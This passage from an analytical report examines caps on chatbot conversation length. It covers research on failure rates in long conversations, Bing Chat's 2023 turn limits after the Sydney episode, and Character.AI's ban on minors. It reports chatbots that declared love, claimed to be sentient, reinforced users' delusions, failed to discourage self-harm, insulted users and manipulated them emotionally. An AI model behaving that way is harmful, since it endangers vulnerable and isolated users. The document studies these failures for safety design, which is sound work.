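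Someone designing a limit also needs a slightly different number from b. A context reset removes the bad replies as well as shortening the context, so it should also remove the effect of imitating them.

### What a reset could remove

Removing the 350 earlier messages would bring GPT-5.4's failure rate from 41.1% back to 30.0%, a cut of about 27%. In the formula for harm averted, that makes r about 0.27 for this one behaviour, if harm is proportional to the failure rate. The other 73% of failures would remain, because they occur even when the model reads only the recent messages. A complete reset would also clear the recent messages, including any warning signs in them.

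The 27% applies only to a user who is already 350 messages in. If the failure rate rises linearly from 30.0% to 41.1% over those messages, and the user is equally likely to need help at any point, the average failure rate is 35.6%. Clearing the history once, halfway through, would lower the average to 32.8%, a relative reduction of 8%. Clearing it every 50 messages would reduce the average by 13%, and no schedule of resets could reduce it by more than 16%. The gain would be larger if people mostly express suicidal thoughts late in a conversation.

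Other behaviours should respond more. If the estimates in the table were also linear, 350 extra messages would raise declarations of love and friendship from 11% of replies to about 32%, and delusional behaviour from 16% to about 30%. Removing those messages would cut the declarations by about two-thirds and delusional behaviour by almost half, but sycophancy would not change. This rough extrapolation suggests that resets are better suited to a chatbot that has slipped into declaring love or behaving delusionally than to one that flatters everybody.

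If a cap makes someone stop at message 350, they get no bad replies until their next session. The 27% is roughly the benefit that remains if they instead open a new conversation and continue immediately.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think resets might help. It fits the logs of the same 19 users with a statistical model in which the effects of delusional messages from either side build up and fade. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier replies had a strong and steady influence on its later ones, which tended to keep delusions going over long stretches.

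A reset cuts the link between the chatbot's old replies and its new ones, unless a stored profile of the user brings the story back. It doesn't change the beliefs the user has already formed, which by this account fade more slowly than the user's influence on the chatbot. However, these estimates come from observed logs, not from an experiment that deliberately broke the link.

### Length compared with the choice of model

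Changing the model reduces harm more than shortening the conversation does. *DelusionEval* puts delusional behaviour at 50.3% in GPT-4o and 15.6% in GPT-5.4 on the same stretches of conversation. GPT-4o failed to discourage self-harm in 70.0% of replies, against 30.0% for GPT-5.4. This 40-point gap is more than three times the 11 points by which GPT-5.4 worsened with 350 extra messages. Even with the long history, GPT-5.4 failed less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (52.6%) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.6%) did with the short one. Because the judge is an OpenAI model, comparisons between companies need more caution than the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

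Newer models do not always behave better. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies, well below the rate for the later GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 declared love, friendship or a unique bond about twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting GPT-5.4 reason longer before replying made no clear difference.

These gaps also give a rough estimate of k, the relative danger of a substitute. If a cap moved a user from a long GPT-5.4 conversation to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rate would rise from 41.1% to 62.6%, so k is about 1.5 on this measure. The cap would then do net harm if more than about two-thirds of the use it removed moved to Gemini. Gemini helped Allan Brooks, but he had described his ideas to it in a new conversation, whereas the replay gives it a conversation that has already gone wrong.

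The direction of length's effect also varies between models. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with one conversation at three lengths. In that conversation, a researcher talking to GPT-5 played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, GPT-5 had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. The tested models received none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a test message, and human raters scored the replies.

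GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse when they had more of the conversation to read, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Claude and GPT-5.2 often drew on their relationship with Lee, the user, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of tone wouldn't seem like a betrayal. A reset would have helped users of GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini, but it would have removed the history that Claude and GPT-5.2 were using. These results come from a single invented conversation, so the size of the effects may not generalize to other people, but they show that a long delusional history doesn't necessarily make a model less safe.

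Oddly, GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with a longer history, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became less safe. This may be because the two experiments start with different amounts of context. In Nicholls and colleagues' shortest version, the model gets one message with no background, so a longer history also gives it the first evidence that Lee is unwell. In the replay of real logs, the short version already includes recent messages, often including a suicidal statement. Perhaps the first few dozen messages mainly add warning signs, while the next few hundred mainly add more of the story.

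If that is right, a service would do better to keep a short record of warning signs than to clear everything. OpenAI reports that training ChatGPT to use such signs improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the user might harm others. The figures come from internal tests on deliberately hard cases, and the company gives no starting rates, so it is hard to judge how many failures remain.

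Signs of danger can also take a long time to appear. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a fictional user whose odd experiences developed into psychosis. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental-health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, which the researchers consider premature, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so by day 6. GPT-4o did so on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did.

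The messages became more alarming over the days, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Six of the models first recognised the problem between days 21 and 26, and they seem to have been reacting more to what the user was writing by then than to the number of messages. A cap at 20 turns would have ended all six conversations shortly before the models recognised the problem. But a model that received the day-21 message in a fresh conversation might have recognised the problem at once, and the experiment didn't test this.

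Models that treated the user as possibly unwell did not always give useful advice. GPT-5.1 Instant began treating the user this way on day 7 but never recommended a break from the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models recommended one on most days.

### Whether companies can train the effect away

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The admission was against the company's interest, which makes it good evidence that the problem was real, but it included no numbers. A chart from October, as Morrin describes it, shows that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew, in a test of up to 40 turns, while the October version was steadier. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the newer models were over 95% reliable in long conversations that the company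 had chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

In the conversations in that chart, users asked for instructions for self-harm. *DelusionEval*, an outside test, found that GPT-5.4 hardly ever facilitated harm, with or without a long history, which broadly matches OpenAI's own results. Training seems to have worked on the behavior OpenAI targeted, but GPT-5.4 still did worse at actively discouraging self-harm as the history grew.

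That is an alternative to a cap, because it leaves the conversation running and reaches people who would have responded to a cap by starting a new conversation. Measures that act during the conversation may also work. In the simulations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), escalation weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies took account of signs of delusion in the user's messages. The 40 turns in OpenAI's test are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the worst cases, so success in that test doesn't show what would happen in the third week of a conversation like Brooks's.

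Accuracy also falls over several turns, but that is a separate problem from psychological harm. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on tasks that a simulated user either explained in full at the start or revealed gradually. Performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower on average when the details came gradually, and models that went wrong did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to misunderstandings about what the user wants rather than a loss of ability, and reports a method that reduces it.

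Someone writing code therefore has a good reason to start again with clear instructions. But a chatbot losing track of a task isn't evidence about delusional spirals, where the problem is almost the reverse because the chatbot follows the conversation much too well.

### Long conversations as a result of the spiral

In all these experiments the researchers decide how much history the model gets, but in ordinary use the person decides when to stop. Someone who believes they are in love with a chatbot, or on the verge of a great discovery, has a strong reason to continue, so a long conversation could be a result of the spiral as well as a cause.

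Moore and colleagues found in the 19 users' logs that declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. They compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the conversation continued more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient, it continued more than 50% longer. The researchers conclude that these topics "could promote or result from" excessive use.

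The study compares messages at the same relative point in each conversation, which mostly shows that romantic messages come from long conversations. The halfway message in a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 still to come, while the halfway message in one of 100 has 50. The result would look the same if romance kept people talking, if people who talk for hours tend to drift into romance, or if loneliness led to both.

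Some of the behaviour does not require a long conversation. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Because the chatbot is responding to what the user has just written, the behaviour could resume almost immediately after a reset.

The logs also show that a cap on each session would fit these users poorly. Their median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, while the longest had 5,067. One user exchanged 121,415 messages in 984 conversations over 583 days, more than 200 messages a day. Half of that user's conversations had 31 messages or fewer. A cap of 50 turns per session would not have affected most of those conversations, although it would have shortened the very long ones that contain a large share of the messages. A daily limit would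 have better matched how this person used the chatbot.

None of these studies measured how people fared after a longer or shorter conversation. Morrin warns that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A better study would ask people how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against the belief and how strongly they want to continue, and would check how they sleep that night. Surveys that link heavier chatbot use to poorer mental health don't show whether longer conversations cause harm, since people who feel worse may use chatbots more.

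No published experiment has randomly assigned conversation caps to vulnerable people, which would be the direct way to find out. Morrin proposes supervised, low-risk experiments in which volunteers try different ways of ending a conversation. These could show whether an enforced stop leaves people calmer or more determined to carry on, but they would probably include few severe cases. A trial among ordinary users would have to be very large to include such cases. OpenAI's estimate implies that only about 50 in 70,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so probably only a company with its own popular chatbot could run such a trial.

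## Bing Chat's turn limits of 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its live Bing chatbot, which about a million people had tried, to five turns. Researchers do something similar in experiments on conversation length, where they remove the history and compare the replies. Microsoft began raising the limit four days later and had apparently dropped it by late 2024. No published figures show whether bad replies became rarer. The limit did little to make users take a break, because they could start a new conversation at once.

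### The launch and the first long conversations

Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023, at first for people on a waiting list. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release publicly until March. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper on the product's safety measures, reports that the model received both the conversation so far and text from the top search results.

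A week after the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked with Bing for about two hours. He told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript ran to 10,000 words. Bing called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name, said that it loved him and insisted that he did not really love his wife. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) describes how Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Bing gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then went back to saying that it wanted to love him. Changing the subject had not removed the earlier messages from the context. Roose said that thinking about the conversation kept him awake that night.

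Bing was hostile to other testers. When the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien tried it, it complained about news coverage of its mistakes, called him ugly and compared him to Hitler. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* quotes a Reddit exchange in which Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user who corrected it, "You have not been a good user." Neither report gives the length of the conversation. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) lists another case in which Bing reacted wildly after someone gave it an Ars Technica article to read. An article can have that effect at any turn, so conversation length probably doesn't explain all of Bing's bad behavior.

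Microsoft reported on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge*, that during the first week of testing Bing could become repetitive or give replies that didn't fit its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Its explanation was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to take on the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought the second problem took so much prompting that most people would never see it. Shorter conversations should help with both problems, since the model has less text to confuse it and the user has fewer chances to steer it, but the user can get more chances by starting a new conversation.

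Microsoft later wrote that its internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions. But the company may have had some warning. Fortune (2023) describes a forum post from November 2022 in which a user named Deepa Gupta shared similar replies from Sydney, the earlier version Microsoft was testing in India. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic.

### What happened at the limit

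On Friday 17 February, Microsoft published another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, which announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explains that Bing would not answer anything else until the user clicked a broom icon, which cleared the context. The user could then send the next message immediately, and could complete ten full sessions in a row before reaching the daily limit.

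The session cap therefore reset the model but hardly gave the person a break. Roose could still have spent most of an evening with Bing by clicking the broom icon every few minutes to start a new conversation. Each conversation would have started without the Sydney persona and its declarations of love, and he would have had five turns to bring them back.

Nearly all the use that such a cap removes moves into the next session, so s in the formula for harm averted is close to 1. The benefit then depends on k, which here is the danger of a fresh conversation relative to more of the old one. Microsoft's two explanations for the bad replies imply quite different values of k. If the model goes wrong slowly as the history builds up, k is low and the reset does a lot of good. If its tone depends mostly on the latest message, k is close to 1 and the reset achieves very little.

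Only the daily limit could make someone stop for the night, and Microsoft soon raised it. At two minutes a turn, a user would take an hour and 40 minutes to reach the first daily limit of 50 turns. By June the limit was 300 turns, which would take ten hours at the same pace. The heaviest user in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied exchanged more than 200 messages a day, or about 100 turns. The first limit would have stopped that person about halfway through an average day, but the June limit would rarely have stopped them.

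The reset also became weaker. When Bing moved from a limited preview to an open one, Microsoft added a chat history so users could keep old conversations. In June 2023, it applied a higher session limit to those conversations too. Microsoft told users in its *Bing Preview Release Notes* that they could go back to chats that had reached the previous limit and "pick up where you left off".

### Microsoft's usage figures

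Microsoft justified the cap with its own data, writing that the vast majority of users found the answers they were looking for within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports similar figures from a spokesperson, who said that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more.

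If "messages" includes Bing's replies, 15 messages is seven or eight turns, so about one session in ten had already run well past the new five-turn limit. An unknown number of others had also exceeded it, ending at six or seven turns. The cap also seemed much lower than the problem required, since Microsoft had said the trouble started at 15 questions, three times the new limit.

The figures count conversations rather than messages, which makes long conversations look less important than they are. If 1% of conversations averaged 100 messages and the rest averaged eight, the long ones would contain about 11% of all messages. The data also can't show whether the same few people held most of the long conversations, which matters if the aim is to protect heavy users.

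The 1% figure suggests that most long conversations caused no public trouble. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. If each tester held only one conversation, 1% would be about 10,000 conversations of 50 or more messages. Either very few of these went badly or most of the bad ones never reached a journalist or Microsoft, and people outside the company cannot tell which.

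### Complaints and increases

Many early testers were unhappy with Bing once the cap was in place. Futurism called it a mere shadow of what it had been and quoted Jacob Aron, an editor at New Scientist, who wrote that Microsoft had "restricted it to the point of being useless". But many of the complaints were about refusals, which longer conversations would not have fixed. In the same few days, Bing had begun to decline questions it used to answer, with a stock apology and a request for patience. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Bing Chat update* (2023) found that it would no longer write a questionnaire, which it had done before.

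On 21 February Microsoft acknowledged in its next post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that many users wanted longer chats back, both to search more effectively and to interact better with the chatbot. The company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and promised further increases.

Microsoft announced some later increases in release notes and others only in executives' tweets, which Neowin reported in articles such as *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*.

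| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Other changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Bing stops discussing itself |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Ordinary searches stop counting towards the limit |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Tone settings, turn counter, tagging system |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Larger context in one of the tone settings |
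| Later in March | 20 | 200 | |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Users can resume chats that had reached the limit |

Microsoft said engineering progress allowed it to move so quickly. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) quotes Mehdi crediting "steady progress with quality of experience" when the session limit reached ten, and notes that he gave no specifics. The tagging system is one likely example. The model receives the user's words, its own earlier replies and text from web pages together, and gHacks reports that it sometimes mistook one for another. The tags helped it tell them apart. If that confusion caused the bad replies, reducing it left much less reason to cut conversations short.

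Microsoft also had commercial reasons to allow longer conversations. It was trying to win search users from Google, and its report on the first week of testing described people using the chatbot for "social entertainment" as a promising market that it hadn't fully foreseen. These users probably had longer conversations than people looking up a fact, so the cap was more likely to interrupt them.

Despite competition, Google also capped conversations when it opened its Bard chatbot to the public on 21 March. Hsiao and Collins, in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023), presented the cap as a way to keep conversations "helpful and on topic". Google would not disclose the limit, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023) reports that users got only a handful of exchanges per session. Bing allowed at least 15 by then.

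In early March Bing was still slow and often returned errors, and gHacks suggested that server load might be one reason Microsoft was holding the daily limit at 100. If so, the daily limit, the only part of the cap that could have given people a break, was partly meant to ration computing power.

### Whether the cap worked

From 17 February until mid-March, no conversation with Bing could reach 15 turns. The cap must therefore have prevented any fault that required a history that long, but this does not show how many of the bad replies required one.

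Microsoft had a way to test whether the turn cap reduced harmful replies. Its April 2023 paper describes a system in which an AI program plays a user and talks to Bing, following templates that experts wrote to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4 then labels the conversations, using guidelines that Microsoft refined until the model's labels agreed closely with people's. Microsoft updated these tests whenever it changed the product or proposed a new safeguard. The paper names the turn cap as the remedy for "conversational drift" but gives no rate of bad replies from before or after the cap.

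It also defines drift as replies that are repetitive, unhelpful or not in Bing's intended tone. A service could eliminate all of these faults in the text without changing how long people stay up talking to it. Microsoft's publications about the cap don't cover how users slept or felt, or what they came to believe.

Even a clear fall in bad replies would be hard to attribute to the cap, because so much else changed. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Bing stopped discussing itself on the same Friday. O'Brien, in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* (2023), thought the company had mostly relied on shorter conversations, but he too noticed the new refusals. His hostile exchange had begun with Bing's complaints about its press coverage, and Comeau got odd replies after encouraging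 it to become sentient. The refusals alone might have ended both conversations as soon as those subjects came up.

In March, Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies, and adjusted behaviour that had made Bing seem "defensive or adversarial". Bing's users were changing too. In mid-February, reporters and hobbyists were deliberately trying to provoke strange replies, and Comeau admits he was one of them. After Roose's transcript, another declaration of love was barely newsworthy, so press coverage would probably have faded even if Bing had stayed the same.

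Microsoft could use its logs to separate some of these explanations. The cap could not directly change Bing's replies in the first five turns of a conversation, so any improvement there must have come from something else, such as the refusals. Microsoft could also compare replies at turns 11 to 15 from before 17 February, when the cap eliminated them, with those from about a month later, when the limit rose from ten to 15. If the later replies were as bad as the earlier ones, the cap had been preventing bad replies, but if they were better, other changes had probably made the cap unnecessary. Microsoft has published neither comparison.

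The increases are weak evidence for the second possibility. The session limit passed 15 turns in March and reached 30 in June, and Microsoft's release notes don't mention the old problem returning. Microsoft had little reason to publicize a recurrence, but it would have had little reason to keep raising the limit if Sydney's behavior had returned. The cap was probably a useful stopgap for a few weeks while Microsoft changed the software.

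That result concerns one model's tone in early 2023. The episode does show that a company can cap conversations on a very popular chatbot within ten days of finding a problem. It also shows how easily a company can loosen a cap whose only stated purpose is to keep the model on track. Once Microsoft believed the model could handle longer conversations, it had no reason to keep the limit.

### How the limits ended

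Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in Bing in November 2023. In January 2024, MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported that the daily limit of 300 no longer applied to the free version. Microsoft's safety paper, updated that February, still listed the turn cap as its measure against drift (Microsoft, 2024). In April, Microsoft removed both the daily and the session limit for paying business customers.

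The date the session limit ended for everyone else is less certain. The best evidence is Chobitsu's support request from October 2024, *Copilot* (2024), which mentions a recent update that had removed the limit. Chobitsu wrote because a conversation with the free version had stopped accepting new messages after reaching about 10,000.

Today's Copilot uses models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers, so Bing's behavior in 2023 doesn't show how Copilot behaves in a long conversation. Newer experiments directly measure drift in long conversations. Microsoft (2026) lists no turn cap among Copilot's safeguards in a product description from November. Copilot can now remember facts between conversations if users ask it to. If software detects signs of suicidal intent, Copilot ends the conversation and shows crisis resources, however many turns have passed. It may also suggest a break after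 long continuous use. Unlike the old cap, this suggestion is meant to help the user, who can still continue the same conversation.

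## Character.AI's two-hour limit and ban for minors

In late 2025 Character.AI, a service for chatting with user-created characters, limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day. Four weeks later it began to end open-ended chat for them. These measures restricted the user's access, whereas Bing's turn cap reset the model and let the user continue. Some teenagers looked for other companion chatbots, and small developers with weaker safeguards tried to recruit them. Nobody seems to have published how many moved and how many stopped, so the case is much better evidence of how displacement happens than of how much occurred.

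### From the lawsuits to the ban

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and by 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users. They could talk to as many characters as they liked, including celebrities and therapists. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites a company figure of 75 minutes a day for average time on the site, though a co-founder's estimate is closer to two hours. The paper's study of 4,172 members of the company's official server on Discord, a group-chat service, found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17.

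Several families had sued the company. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) describes two of the cases. One concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In the other, two Texas families accuse the company of psychologically abusing their children, aged 11 and 17. They say a chatbot suggested to one of the children that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The US Federal Trade Commission was also asking seven companies, including Character.AI, how their chatbots affect children.

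The first case complicates the design of limits. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that the boy's mother had taken away his phone as a punishment and that he became despondent, which she later understood as a mix of withdrawal and grief. The conversations may have harmed him, and so may the way they stopped. One case can't separate the two effects, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But a bioethicist told KQED that the abrupt loss of a chatbot could make the weeks around the ban "a vulnerable time" for other teenagers.

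On 29 October 2025 the company announced the two-hour daily limit, with immediate effect. It said it would reduce the allowance to zero over the following weeks, by 25 November. In a blog post quoted by Government Technology, the company wrote that it did not take the step "lightly". But its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* that it "wasn't a very hard decision". According to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), the company had already tried parental controls and stricter filters.

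Unlike Bing's session cap, the two-hour limit covered the whole day. If the 75-minute average is right, the limit would not have affected the typical user and would have cut only the heaviest use. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts on parenting and teenage forums, quotes a parent whose child talked to the app for "three hours a night", which the limit would have cut by an hour. It is unclear whether such a limit protects anyone. This one lasted less than four weeks, and the company doesn't appear to have published what happened to teenagers' use or sleep in that time.

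After the cutoff, under-18s could still read their old chats and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company also promised tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters, and pointed teenagers to online forums and mental-health resources. Anand told the BBC that the new storytelling features would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot (*Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*), but he admitted that people used the features other than chat far less (TechYes, *Character ai under 18 chat ban*). The new features were probably safer than chat, but few teenagers were likely to want them as much.

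### How the company estimated ages

Users can type in any date of birth, so Character.AI built a model that estimated their ages from the kinds of character they chose, along with other data from the site and third parties. TechYes reports that the company applied the model to new and existing users and moved anyone it flagged to the version for teenagers. A flagged adult could prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) describes facial recognition and government ID as the last resort.

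A model like this could mistakenly flag an adult who likes school stories or miss a 15-year-old who prefers characters popular with adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the checks the day after the announcement. Blake and colleagues write that users could easily avoid restrictions by giving a false age, a weakness the new model should have reduced. There seems to be no public figure for how many minors still got through.

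Evasion, unlike displacement, means that a limit removes less harm on the service itself, because a teenager who gets past the age check keeps using that service.

The age checks also put some people off. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe a user who left a platform after it switched them to a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they were afraid of being hacked or identified. The safeguard caused this user to leave, whether they were a minor or an adult.

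### The developers who recruited departing users

The fullest account of where people went is The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026). The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play sites and spoke to four developers. It found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives after the ban, and developers ready to provide them. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI alone in three weeks and launched it in March, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it.

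Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Campo could read every conversation on Seewa AI, although the site told users their chats were encrypted and private. Users also uploaded photographs, and the site's software had tagged about a third of them as "intimate". Minh Luong designed another service, OpenCharacter, to let users connect their own models, including ones that had no safeguards and would "pretty much say anything". He had also read many of the conversations and found what people were doing "quite disturbing". Some sites tried to attract young users with characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm.

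Character.AI was not safe either. Nolan describes one of its chatbots, modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The Bureau also cites a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI, and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the chatbots' replies. A teenager who moved to a small site would have faced some of the same risks, along with a developer reading the chats and perhaps a model with no filters.

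Seewa AI gave non-paying users only ten messages a day, so a teenager without a bank card might have found it more restrictive than Character.AI's two-hour limit. Campo set the message limit to sell subscriptions. He also built a system that emailed people who had stopped chatting for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

### Which arrivals the ban caused

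The Bureau's fourth developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, runs AICHIKI, a role-play app, from Romania. Only two of the four services definitely opened after the ban.

| Service | Launch | Users, by the developer's account | Could some have joined before the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HereHaven | January 2026 | No total | No |
| Seewa AI | March 2026 | Nearly 400 | No |
| OpenCharacter | No date | 100,000 | Yes |
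| AICHIKI | No date | No total | Yes |

OpenCharacter is by far the largest of the services for which a figure is available, and when its users arrived is the least certain. Luong said users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities, but he meant soon after he started promoting the service, which could have been before the ban. He got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

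Even people who joined after the ban may have moved for another reason. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of Reddit posts complaining that Character.AI had become useless, and several forums for finding alternatives or resisting the company's changes. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, identifies topics about comparing companion apps and switching between them for better features. The people Colley says are leaving Character.AI may well include adults whom the ban didn't affect.

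Many users may have left well before the ban. DemandSage, a statistics website whose figures are hard to check, reports that Character.AI's monthly users peaked at 28 million in mid-2024 and fell to 20 million by 2026. If under-18s made up about 10% of 20 million users, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, the ban affected roughly two million people, about a quarter of the eight million drop in monthly users.

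The Reddit threads in which teenagers asked for alternatives are the best evidence that the ban itself led some people to other services. The threads don't show how many of those teenagers found another service or how long they stayed.

### How many people moved

The numbers in the Bureau's report are small compared with two million teenagers. Seewa AI's 400 users would be 0.02% of that total. OpenCharacter's 100,000 users would be 5%, even if all of them were displaced minors, which is very unlikely. The Bureau says others turned to big uncensored services, which could have taken far more, but gives no figures for them.

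Website traffic doesn't show whether the ban kept minors away. Jones reports about 184 million visits a month to Character.AI when the ban began, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, and DemandSage gives 194.4 million for January 2026. If minors had made a tenth of the visits and all had left, the total should have fallen by about 18 million. Instead it seems to have risen by about 10 million. Adult use may have grown, or minors may have kept visiting to read old chats or after getting past the age check. The two figures may also not be comparable, and neither includes use of the phone app.

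Traffic to rivals shows no obvious surge. Similarweb, a web-analytics company, listed PolyBuzz as Character.AI's closest competitor in both November 2025 and January 2026, but a ranking can't show how many people moved. Visits to the website of Chai, another companion service, fell by 8% in December, from 2.5 million to 2.3 million, according to the tracking page *CHAI*. An influx of teenagers should have raised visits, though these figures again cover all ages and leave out the app. Some teenagers may also have moved to ChatGPT, which is so popular that their arrival would barely affect its traffic.

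No public app-store, traffic or survey figure seems to isolate the movement of minors, so claims that most of them moved elsewhere, or that most of them quit, are guesses.

### What users wrote about losing access

Teenagers' reactions were often intense. "I cried over it for days," one wrote on Reddit, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. WDEF quotes Olga Lopez, aged 13: "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." She could still read her old chats, so she presumably meant that she could no longer continue them. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

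*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people write about losing a chatbot. Software searched five Reddit forums and picked out about 86,500 posts that seemed to discuss such a loss, and the researchers read about 800 of them closely. The researchers supported the ban on minors as a safety measure but report that several users called it "absolute hell".

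They also found that many users thought of their companion as separate from the company that ran it, and so tried to carry its "essence" to another service using saved conversations and descriptions of its personality. One user moved a companion from ChatGPT to an app called Kindroid. This habit makes displacement easier. Character.AI left old chats readable, which let teenagers keep their history but may also have given them the material to rebuild a character elsewhere.

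People who saw the change as reversible often got stuck trying to bring the companion back. One described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who had chosen to leave usually seemed more settled. One set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and stressed the value of not facing it alone. Another was grateful to a chatbot for help in coming out as transgender and left to live more fully offline. But quitting by choice could hurt too. A married man who uninstalled his app to protect his family life wrote that he felt "empty".

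The people who felt that relief had chosen to stop. Teenagers whom a company cut off may not feel it, though some of them may have wanted help stopping. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 830 posts about "addiction" to Character.AI, all from before the ban. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* summarises another study of forum posts, in which some teenagers said they had lost sleep, struggled with schoolwork and strained their relationships because of overuse. About a quarter of those posts suggested that the writer used Character.AI for emotional or psychological support, so the service could be both a problem and a way of coping.

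Namvarpour and colleagues looked at 3,930 posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. One writer had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because of their age. Others accepted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing the comfort and creative uses. They wanted time to adjust and something to replace the chatbot. Character.AI gave nearly four weeks' notice and a shrinking time allowance, which is more gradual than most such changes, but some users still found the change abrupt.

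### How far the forum studies can be trusted

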